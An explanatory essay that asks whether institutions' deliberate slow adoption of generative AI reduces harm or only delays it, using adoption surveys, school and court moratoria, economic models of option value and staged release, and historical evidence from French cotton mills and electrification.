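# Does deliberate slow adoption by institutions reduce AI harms or only delay them?

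## What would show that slow adoption reduces harm instead of delaying it?

Slow adoption means choosing to take up a new technology later, or in smaller steps, than an organisation could. Since generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, came into wide use in autumn 2022, hospitals, schools, courts, banks and firms have each had to decide how fast to adopt it. Some now use it for almost everything. Others have barred it or run pilots, which are limited, reversible trials meant to help them learn before committing. People disagree about whether slower adopters will have less harm in total or the same harm a few years later.

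Some argue that waiting gives institutions time to develop safeguards and learn lessons, so that they adopt something safer, while others argue that it only leaves them behind and scrambling to catch up. On the cautious side, *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), a template policy from the nonprofit Fairplay, accompanies an open letter in which more than 200 organisations and experts call for a five-year national pause on AI in schools. They cite risks to academic integrity and to pupils' data, thinking and mental health. On the other side, Ryan McManus, who advises company boards on AI, warned in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, a Fortune commentary under the byline of Nick Lichtenberg (2026), that cautious executives "have competitors that won't wait".

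### What counts as waiting, and what counts as harm

An institution is an organisation that decides as one body which tools its people use, and whose decision affects others who had little say in it, such as patients, pupils, borrowers, defendants and customers. AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam, electricity and computing, which means that most of the economy comes to use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. The steady improvement is the best reason to wait, but waiting never shuts AI out completely because so much of the economy comes to use it.

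Deliberate delay means choosing to adopt later or more gradually than is possible, but many late adopters made no such choice. In 2024 the Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey asked small US firms an open question about AI, and more than 8,500 answered. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, found that just over half neither used AI nor planned to, and they sorted the reasons. Some owners lacked money, time, staff or legal clearance. One wrote, "I don't know how, and there is nobody to teach me." Others delayed deliberately, such as a precision machine shop that needs perfect parts. It used AI for less demanding tasks but judged it too unpredictable for the rest, for now. Another group ruled AI out permanently, which is a different decision from postponing it.

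Outsiders have difficulty telling whether slow adoption is deliberate. Sanchez-Moyano and her co-authors could not determine whether the firms that saw no use for AI had studied it or did not know what it could do.

Harm comes in three kinds. Own-use harm is caused by an institution's own use of the technology. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired engineers to train them, according to the Lichtenberg piece. Harm from others' use reaches an institution or its public because somebody else uses the technology. A court that has never used AI still receives briefs that lawyers drafted with it, including some with invented citations. One small business in the Federal Reserve's survey rejected AI outright but complained of "all the problems it keeps causing for us and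 our customers". Harm of non-use is harm that the technology would have prevented. If AI would help judges get through a heavy caseload, as its proponents in the courts believe, a litigant who waits an extra year for a ruling because the court doesn't use it has suffered this kind of harm.

Delay postpones the harm from an institution's own use of AI and leaves the harm from others' use roughly unchanged, while the harm from not using AI builds up for as long as the institution waits.

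### The test

Researchers could test whether slow adoption reduces harm by comparing how much harm early and late adopters cause each year through their own use of the technology, after the same number of years of use. If both groups cause the same harm, waiting has only delayed it. If late adopters cause less, waiting has reduced it. If they cause more, the extra harm comes from hurried adoption, meaning adoption under a deadline, a crisis or competitive pressure that leaves too little time for testing, training and safeguards.

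Postponing harm can benefit whoever postpones it, as economic models of waiting show, but that benefit is different from reducing the harm.

The comparison has to run over the same length of use and not over the same calendar years. A small model makes the reason plain. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no data set. Let the yearly harm from an institution's own use be

100 × (1 − a)^t × (1 − b)^s

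where t is the number of years since the technology appeared and s is the number of years for which the institution has used it. The rate a is the yearly improvement that comes to everyone, users or not, as products get safer and other people's mistakes become known. An institution collects it through learning by waiting. The rate b is the yearly improvement that comes only from own use, or learning by doing. Take a = 20% and b = 30%, and let one institution adopt at once while another waits two years.

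| Years since the technology appeared | Yearly harm, immediate adopter | Yearly harm, adopter that waits two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | none yet |
| 1 | 56.0 | none yet |
| 2 | 31.4 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Total over first five years of use | about 215 | about 137 |

Over five years of use, the late adopter suffers 36% less harm than the early adopter. At year 4, however, it suffers about twice as much, 20.1 against 9.8, because it has two fewer years of practice. Someone who looked only at that year would wrongly conclude that waiting had backfired.

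Adding up all harm to date produces the opposite mistake. If a is zero, nothing improves unless the institution itself uses the technology. Both institutions then suffer about 277 units of harm over their first five years of use, so the late adopter only delays its harm. But at the end of year 4 the late adopter has had only three of its five years, and its running total is 219. It appears to have saved 58 units, which it will suffer over the next two years.

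A two-year wait multiplies the harm from an institution's own use by (1 − a)², whatever the rate b at which it learns from that use, as long as it learns at the same speed when it starts late. For this kind of harm, the case for waiting therefore depends on a, or how much improves without the institution's help. It also depends on others adopting first, because an institution cannot learn from other people's mistakes if everybody waits.

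Suppose a late adopter rushes, and skipped tests and poor training multiply its harm by the same factor every year. If harm would otherwise fall 20% for each year of waiting, a factor of about 1.56 (1/0.8²) would cancel the gain from a two-year wait. A five-year pause of the kind requested in the Fairplay letter would cut own-use harm to about a third, so rushing would have to roughly triple the harm to cancel the gain. This assumes the 20% annual decline holds for all five years.

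The hurry factor also makes one result of the test ambiguous. If a late adopter's curve matches the early adopters' exactly, perhaps nothing improved during the wait, and the institution could have started sooner without causing more harm. Or perhaps a good deal improved but a rushed start cancelled the gain, in which case the remedy is to spend the wait preparing. Researchers can't tell which happened from the curves alone, so they also need to know how the late adopter introduced AI.

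The formula leaves out the harm of not using the technology, which can reverse the conclusion. Over the seven years in the table, the immediate adopter suffers about 223 units of harm from its own use and the late adopter about 137. If each of the two idle years caused more than about 43 units of harm through errors, delays or illnesses that the technology would have prevented, waiting was the worse choice, even though the late adopter's curve is lower at every point. That harm may be close to zero for a school that postpones an essay-writing tool but substantial for a hospital that postpones a good diagnostic aid.

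### Why real comparisons mislead

Institutions decide when to adopt AI, and those that adopt early already differ from the rest. Observers can mistake these existing differences for results of adoption, which is called a selection effect. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked account records for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, to the finances of public companies and found that US adopters were larger and more valuable and spent more heavily on research and development. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found more AI use at younger and more productive firms.

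Nine in ten of the same executives reported that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years, so most of the productivity advantage was probably there already. More productive firms may well have fewer accidents with any new tool, which would make early adoption look safer than it is in a raw comparison. They also have more customers to harm and more people watching them, which would make it look more dangerous. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

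The usual way to deal with selection is an experiment, and economists have come close to running one. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* summarises a trial in which Zoë Cullen and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 Italian firms what share of their competitors used AI or robotics. The firms' guesses were about 25 percentage points too low on average, so some firms were behind without having decided to be. The researchers then gave a random half the true figures. This raised those firms' plans for robots but left their plans for AI almost unchanged, so comparing the two halves years later would show little about the effect of adopting AI sooner.

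People in institutions that adopt AI late may already be using it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks at firms that have not formally adopted it. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work. The two numbers count different things, and large firms employ many people, so the gap is not all unsanctioned use (staff or students using AI tools without the institution's approval), but some of it surely is. The Fairplay model policy applies only to sanctioned use by pupils, so a school could adopt it word for word and still suffer a good part of the own-use harm it meant to postpone, without the supervision that sanctioned use would have had.

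Unreported incidents also make harm hard to measure. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that two federal judges acknowledged in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to draft court orders that misidentified people and misquoted state law. Replying to an inquiry from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the judges explained that the drafts had skipped the usual review in chambers. Such errors are more likely to be noticed in public court orders, which opposing lawyers read closely, than in a bank's internal credit memos. Even in the courts, the error rate is unknown because the number of users is unknown. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that judges have often made their own decisions about AI and do not always disclose its use. Uneven reporting can also make a late adopter that logs every fault look worse than an early adopter that never checked.

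Finally, much of the harm falls on people whose losses the institution doesn't record. When a faulty model turns down a borrower, the borrower goes elsewhere and the bank records nothing. Early adopters can also harm late ones. A graphic artist who answered the Federal Reserve's question had no general plan to use AI and feared that other people's use of it would ruin the trade. If that happened, a comparison of the two groups would count the loss among late adopters, even though firms that adopted early had caused it.

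### How many are waiting

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the official measure of AI use by US firms, asks employer businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two. The rate was 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Over six surveys to early October, the rate averaged 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

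The Bureau has changed the question's wording twice, which breaks the series. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it then widened the question to any business function. Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The results also need care because few businesses respond. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of around 10% for the longer AI questionnaire the Bureau ran between November 2025 and February 2026, though that still came to some 117,000 businesses.

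Other measures of adoption are much higher. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported AI use at 69% of firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites 55.9% for September 2026 from the payments company Ramp, which counts any customer that paid for an AI product that month. The choice of measure therefore determines which firms count as late adopters.

Roughly three in four firms did not report using AI in the Census count, but the headline rate does not show how many of them chose to wait. The sector rates don't show this either. In spring 2026, about 14% of retail businesses used AI, compared with 39.7% in the information sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but shops may have little use for it. Health care has a reputation for caution, yet its rate is slightly above the national rate.

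The clearest deliberate delay is in public bodies, which a survey of businesses does not cover. On September 2, 2026, the New York City Mayor's Office (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children or two-thirds of enrolment, with pilots in a small number of high school classrooms. City officials say the restrictions will allow time to study the technology's effects, News From The States reported. Los Angeles also has a moratorium, and a committee there will recommend safeguards to the school board by the end of the 2026–27 school year, according to K-12 Dive.

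Courts are also moving slowly, though more of them are trying AI tools. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, told Minnesota Lawyer that the court was "very cautious" and was still finding out whether its AI tool was accurate and saved time. He said the preliminary results were very positive.

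## When does economic theory favour waiting?

An irreversible step can be worth postponing even when it looks mildly profitable today, because waiting lets people learn more before they commit. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open the option value of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for natural land that developers could never restore, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made it a standard tool for analysing business investment under uncertainty.

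Since 2023 several economists have applied the idea to AI. They ask how fast a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everybody's gains and losses, would let a new technology spread while nobody knows how much harm it will do. Their answers differ mostly because some assume that people learn about harm by waiting, while others assume that people learn about it only by using the technology.

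### News that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a new technology's harms just from time passing. Their model economy has many sectors, which all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.

The model allows for a disaster, meaning the discovery that the new technology has many harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment or cyberattacks that halt production. If this happens, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot stop using it. The paper's example is secondary schooling. Once pupils have language models, it may be impossible to take them away, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

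Let μ be the probability that a disaster is on its way, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is. As long as nothing happens, μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Here the evidence is that no disaster has happened yet. A quiet year is slightly more likely if there is no hidden disaster, so each one makes the planner slightly more confident that there is none. Suppose μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so that a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. The equation doesn't include the number of users, so society would learn just as fast if nobody used the technology.

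The planner then decides sector by sector. Write Q_O and Q_N for the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N for their yearly growth, ρ for the rate at which the planner discounts the future, η for the probability that a sector cannot switch back, and D for a sector's damage after a disaster as a multiple of its output with the new technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner lets a sector switch when

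Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is its expected loss this year, which is the chance that the disaster strikes (μλ), times the chance of being stuck with the new technology (η), times the cost of being stuck. That cost is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its own output, both added up over the whole future.

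If every sector could switch back to the old technology, η would be zero and so would the right-hand side. The planner would then switch each sector as soon as the new technology was better. All the value of waiting in this model therefore comes from irreversibility.

Waiting here prevents harm instead of postponing it, because a sector that still uses the old technology when the disaster happens never adopts the new one and so avoids the damage. In the meantime, the planner gives up the extra output that the sector could have produced, and if no disaster would have occurred anyway, this sacrifice prevents no harm.

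### A rollout that takes decades

Acemoglu and Lensman assign values to the rule's parameters to see how slow "gradual" might be. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, double the roughly 10% that AI experts gave for existential risk in a 2022 survey, to include lesser harms. They assume that half of the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that the planner discounts the future at 4% a year. The two technologies start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2% a year while the new one improves by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

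Solving the rule year by year with these inputs gives a path on which the planner takes about 40 years to reach full adoption in the slower-growing case and almost 60 in the faster-growing one.

| Quiet years so far | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using a technology that grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
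| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the 2.6% case, no sector switches for about 18 years. Most sectors then switch within about 15 years, once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

The table is an illustration and should not guide anyone's timetable. Its growth inputs come from a 2023 McKinsey forecast, made when ChatGPT was less than a year old, that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth up to 2040. Acemoglu and Lensman used the bottom of that range and a value from the middle. They could not have used the top, because total growth would then exceed the 4% discount rate, making the future infinitely valuable and the calculation impossible.

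The result also depends on how many adopting sectors cannot go back to the old technology. If that share were one in ten instead of one in two, the same rule would reach full adoption in the 2.6% case after about 22 years instead of 43. A new technology that started out 10% better than the old one would make less difference, moving full adoption up to about year 39.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

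In the table, the planner switches the first sectors earlier when growth is faster, at about year 9 instead of year 18, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. From about year 22, though, the faster-growing technology has fewer users than the slower-growing one.

Faster growth can favour slower adoption for two reasons. First, damage grows with capability, so a technology that improves quickly also becomes dangerous quickly. Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. A few years' delay then loses only a small share of the total benefits, while being stuck with the damage would be an enormous loss. As growth approaches 4%, the planner's adoption falls towards zero.

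This result holds only if the damage is large and proportional to capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant in an appendix, faster progress calls for faster adoption, and the overall rollout is much quicker. They think that the dangers people fear from AI mostly grow with its capability. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less so for much of the harm that institutions cause by using AI themselves, such as a wrong dose in a discharge summary, since a more capable tool may make fewer such mistakes. For harm of this kind, rapid progress is still a reason to wait, but the reason is that later versions will be safer.

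In the journal version, which has the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) kept the calibration and its results but stated the results more cautiously. They moved the case of small damage, where faster growth speeds adoption, into the main text. They also limited the abstract's claim to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity and warned that the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

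The 2023 paper also reverses an inequality. It states that adoption speeds up when the new technology's growth advantage is above a certain threshold, but the correct condition is that the advantage is below the threshold. The threshold rises without limit, so adoption eventually speeds up.

### Why firms move too fast

Firms are less patient than the planner because they apply the same rule but count only the damage they bear themselves, not the damage to everybody.

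Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap by assuming that firms act on the square root of the social damage, measured as a multiple of output. If a sector's damage would be four times its output, its firms act as if it were twice. With 2.6% growth, firms use the technology in 92% of sectors in year 30, compared with 29% under the planner. They reach full adoption after about 31 years instead of 43.

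Sectors can adopt AI in the wrong order as well as at the wrong speed. If the sectors that harm society most suffer least themselves, they adopt first, although the planner would have them adopt last. Social media platforms, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to democracy.

A tax on use can correct all of this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected harm that the firm ignores. The tax falls towards zero over time only if λ is greater than g_N, so that confidence grows faster than the potential damage. But the government would need to know a great deal about each sector to set these rates. A single rate slows firms down but doesn't change the order in which they adopt.

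Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a scheme they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below a certain level of social damage may adopt the technology whenever they choose, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that if every firm ignores some of the damage it does, some sandbox is better than leaving firms alone. On the day a firm in a high-damage sector would switch, it is indifferent between switching and waiting, so a slightly longer wait costs it almost nothing, while everyone else avoids a risk that the firm had not taken into account.

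New York City's one-year school moratorium is somewhat similar, since it bars one sensitive use for a fixed time. A year is very short in the model, because one year without a disaster lowers the probability of disaster only from 20% to about 19%. The city will learn more if it uses the year to study the effects.

### News that comes only from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes the assumption about learning and gives nearly the opposite advice. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he asks what the planner should do if harm appears only when people use the technology, rather than through "lab learning", his term for news that arrives without adoption.

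His model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses a share x of all possible uses to adopt. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If the technology is harmful, the planner discovers this during the first period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. The planner then decides about adoption in the second period, whose payoffs count δ times as much as the first's.

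Suppose the benefit is b = 1, the damage is d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the expected damage, 4μ, were smaller than the benefit, so the probability of harm, μ, would have to be below 1/4.

Now let use reveal the harm, and let the planner withdraw the technology if it does. Suppose μ is 0.3. Adopting everywhere yields 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period, a loss on average. But the planner then knows the truth. With probability 0.7 the technology is harmless and yields another 1, worth 0.9 today, and otherwise the planner drops it and gets nothing. The total is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.43, which beats the zero from never starting. In general, adopting everywhere is worth

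b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

and this is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which here is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. A planner who can learn and retreat should therefore adopt some technologies that look harmful on average. Gans's January 2024 draft prints this cut-off with a minus sign in the denominator, which would put it at 0.61, but at that probability the expression above is about −1.1.

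If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays in the second. The planner can still hold back the rest until it sees whether harm appears. Adopting a share x first, and everything later if no harm has shown, is worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first term is the ordinary expected gain. The second is the worth of the information. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, and zero again when x is 1, because a planner who has already adopted everywhere has nothing left to hold back. The best share lies where the slope of the whole expression is zero:

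x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

At μ = 0.2 this gives 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69%. A planner who could not learn would adopt everywhere at that probability, so the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more careful.

It also makes a pessimistic planner more willing to adopt. Between 0.25 and about 0.29, the planner still adopts a little under half, at an expected loss in the first period, to learn whether to adopt more. Above about 0.29, it does better by never starting. For this case too, the draft's printed formulas don't match its stated payoff. They give 94% instead of 69%, and an upper cut-off of 0.33 instead of about 0.29.

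The table shows the share that the planner adopts in the first period under each assumption.

| Probability of harm | Nothing to learn | Use reveals harm, adoption reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of this applies if laboratory work would reveal the harm anyway. If adoption is reversible, learning then gives the planner no reason either to adopt or to wait, so the planner decides on the current odds of harm. If adoption is irreversible, the planner waits, as Acemoglu and Lensman advise. Judging by the journal article's abstract, Gans (2025) keeps the main conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

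Gans's case depends most on the assumption that one period of full use is certain to expose any harm. Many harms take longer to appear. If a period of full use exposed the harm only half the time, the reversible cut-off would drop from 0.39 to about 0.30, not far above the 0.25 cut-off for a planner who learns nothing. Early use reveals little about a skill that staff lose over ten years, and a lack of early problems may reassure people who ought to worry.

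### Which kind of learning is more realistic?

Slow adoption reduces some harms and only delays others. Gans points to drugs, medical treatments and building codes as fields where testing before use works well, because a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test. He expects testing to work less well where AI changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but have broader effects once everyone uses it. He thinks testing could also lead a cautious regulator to hold back a useful tool. An early study in schools might find that generative AI makes assessment harder and demotivates students, even though over a longer period it gives them new and personal ways to learn.

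How hard a technology is to reverse varies just as much. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes two that were replaced, the refrigerant freon and leaded petrol. Both did serious damage, and governments eventually forced a move to substitutes that cost more at first. The choice of nuclear reactor design was harder to reverse. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies built on that work, and rival designs fell behind. Switching to heavy-water reactors became expensive, even though they were probably safer.

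On this account, adopting a technology becomes irreversible when the alternative stops improving or disappears. An institution can slow that process by keeping people who know the old way of working. Ford, for example, could rehire its veteran engineers, but a firm whose former engineers had all retired could not have done the same.

### A speed limit that moves with the news

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) puts both kinds of learning into one model. In each period a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm may learn from scaling up and from the passage of time, and the two sources can overlap. A side effect might show only after enough time at a given scale, and a new result can change what an earlier one meant.

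The firm bears less of the harm than society does, or keeps more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how large this difference is and may lack information the firm has. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a hard cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself given public information, and adjusts it as that information changes. Below the cap, the firm can scale up as it likes and pays nothing.

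They prove that no other policy offers a better guarantee in the worst case. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the cap works as well as steering the technology directly, which is the best the regulator could do. If the firm knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, society gains, because the firm has less to lose than society and has still seen reason to hold back. They also show that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

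Koh and Sanguanmoo add a reason to go slowly that doesn't depend on learning. Waiting gives people time to write laws, build institutions and do safety research, which may make a harmful technology harmless. They assume that this is harder once the technology has reached a large scale.

Unlike a speed limit, a pause holds the cap at today's level regardless of new information. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal and, in their view, had not caused significant harm. Their proof supports speed limits as a type of policy, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

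### Testing on a few before releasing to all

In Gans's model, the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use, so a small trial reveals little. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the first users add the most to the chance of learning something. A test on m users yields information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which information is certain and α is less than 1. With α = 1/2, a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of yielding information, and a test on 25% of κ has a 50% chance.

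When a technology looks too risky to release to everyone, some test is always worth running, provided that adoption is reversible and setting up the test costs nothing. The best test size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from acting on the results to the net harm that each additional user causes today. A developer ignores most of the harm to others and is assumed to be more optimistic, so its ratio is higher than society's and it tests on too many people. With α = 1/2, a developer whose ratio is three times society's would run a test nine times as large, up to the limit κ.

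Making developers pay for the damage they cause would stop them releasing too early if everyone agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it still releases too early. The government could instead tax developers in advance and adjust the tax for their optimism, but it can't observe how optimistic they are, and they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Liability after the event is an even weaker deterrent for a developer that couldn't pay for a very large loss.

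Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first allows either full release or only a test with a limited number of users. After a test, it approves or withdraws the product. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes.

Their proposal resembles existing practice. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes, where firms test financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. When Guerreiro and his co-authors first presented their paper, many people doubted that a developer would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The co-authors now cite Anthropic's April 2026 decision to limit access to its Claude Mythos model. These examples show that staged release is workable, but not that it reduced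 harm, since nobody can compare them with the same products released all at once.

The case for testing weakens when adoption is irreversible. In the model by Guerreiro and his co-authors, irreversibility removes the regulator's second decision, so test results come too late to use. The regulator should then allow a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. In Gans's model, the planner still gains from partial use when adoption is irreversible, because it can hold back uses that have not yet started. This seems closer to the position of a school system that can let one year group use a tool before the others.

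The paper also considers harm that users do to themselves without noticing, such as weaker memory or less engagement after long reliance on a language model. People who overlook such harm will pay more for the product than if they noticed it, so demand doesn't alert the developer to the problem. This makes the gap between what developers do and what society would want wider than it would be with harm to others alone. This is probably the most relevant part of the paper for schools, because pupils can't easily judge what they are not learning.

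### From a planner to a hospital

In all four models, someone either chooses for society or restrains a firm that ignores society's losses. A hospital or bank, by contrast, controls only its own adoption. If it waits, others carry on, and it learns from their experience without using the technology itself. A planner would have to allow some use to get the same information.

Institutions can adopt too fast because they ignore some of the harm they do to others, or too slowly because they ignore what others could learn from their use. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out the second problem, because in their model information about the technology arrives whether or not anyone adopts it. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's policies and that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether a particular bank or hospital is moving too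 fast. Rivalry between adopters, which none of these models includes, would complicate the question further.

Some public bodies are closer to the planner's position. The New York City school system decides for hundreds of thousands of children and has some reason to consider the harm to all of them, but it can't control what they use at home.

The table sets out which assumptions lead to which advice.

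| Model | Can adopters go back? | How do people learn about harm? | Who bears the harm? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Half of sectors cannot | With time, whoever uses it | Mostly people outside the firm | Adopt gradually and bar the most harmful uses until a set date |
| Gans, reversible | Yes | Through use | Society, and the planner counts it all | Adopt widely, even at some expected loss, to find out sooner |
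| Gans, irreversible | No | Through use | Society, and the planner counts it all | Adopt part and hold back the rest, or don't start if harm is likely |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | Both ways | Society more than the firm | Cap the scale and move the cap with the news |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, reversible | Yes | Through a limited test | Mostly people other than the developer | Test on a few users, then approve or withdraw |
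| Guerreiro and colleagues, irreversible | No | Too late to act on | Mostly people other than the developer | Release only if expected benefits exceed expected harms |

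## How did late adopters of steam, electricity, cars and computers fare?

Waiting helps only if what early users learn reaches the people who wait and changes what they do. Economists and historians have measured this for several older technologies. Late factories often did better than early ones, but late countries mostly did not, and the harms of cars, coal and asbestos each followed a different course. Hardly any of these latecomers chose to wait. Most were poor or went into business later, so their history is better evidence about the effects of being late than about the effects of deciding to delay.

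### Later cotton mills were better mills

The best evidence comes from French cotton. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors built machines that spun many threads at once, and spinning, which women had mostly done at home with a wheel, moved into factories. France followed some decades later. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses records of 340 French spinning mills from a government survey of 1806 and 528 from a census taken around 1840. All of these mills used the new machines, so the differences between them don't come from some mills still spinning by hand. For comparison, the paper uses similar records for metalworks and paper mills, which also adopted new British techniques in this period but had already been operating in plants for centuries.

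In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average output per worker rose by about 127% over those years (the paper reports 82%, but that is a difference in logarithms). Most of the growth was at the bottom of the range, where productivity rose by 3.9% a year, against 1.0% at the top. This was mainly because unproductive mills closed and better ones opened, as bad mills rarely became good ones. Only 5% of the mills operating in 1806 were still there in 1840, compared with 12% of paper mills and 38% of metalworks.

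Owners could buy the machines from French builders, but nobody yet knew how to design a spinning factory. Owners had to arrange the machines in the order of the work and get power to each one on every floor. The walls had to withstand the vibration, daylight had to reach the spindles, and cotton dust caught fire easily. Owners also had to work out how to pay people whose pace depended on the whole line. Juhász and colleagues model these as tasks that depend on one another, so that one bad choice makes the whole plant less productive, which explains why so many early mills were very unproductive.

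Floor plans of 59 mills show that owners were searching for a good layout. Before 1820 they built everything from single-storey sheds to seven-storey blocks, some long and narrow and others square. After 1820 most mills had about three floors and were about twice as long as they were wide. Mills with roughly those proportions were also more likely to survive.

Newcomers gained from this. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, and the gap hardly changed after adjusting for newer machines, size and the number of spindles per worker. By 1840, when good layouts were common, younger mills had no advantage. The newcomers of 1806 were ahead even though the older mills had more practice and the worst mills of that generation had already closed, so people in this industry learned more by waiting than by running a mill.

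That learning did not spread far. In 1806, mills far from a highly productive mill did markedly worse than those close to one, though the researchers present this as a correlation, not as proof of copying. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and British millers wrote few manuals before the 1830s. French owners learned by hiring engineers who had just finished building a mill nearby. British designs did not always suit French mills, which ran mostly on water power in the countryside, while British mills moved to steam in crowded towns.

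Juhász and colleagues conclude that owners who understood all this had a reason to delay and learn from others' mistakes. The records cannot show how many did so on purpose. They also measure output rather than injuries, so they cannot show whether later mills were safer for workers.

### Electricity, computers and the dip before the gain

Factory electrification was slow for a similar reason. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

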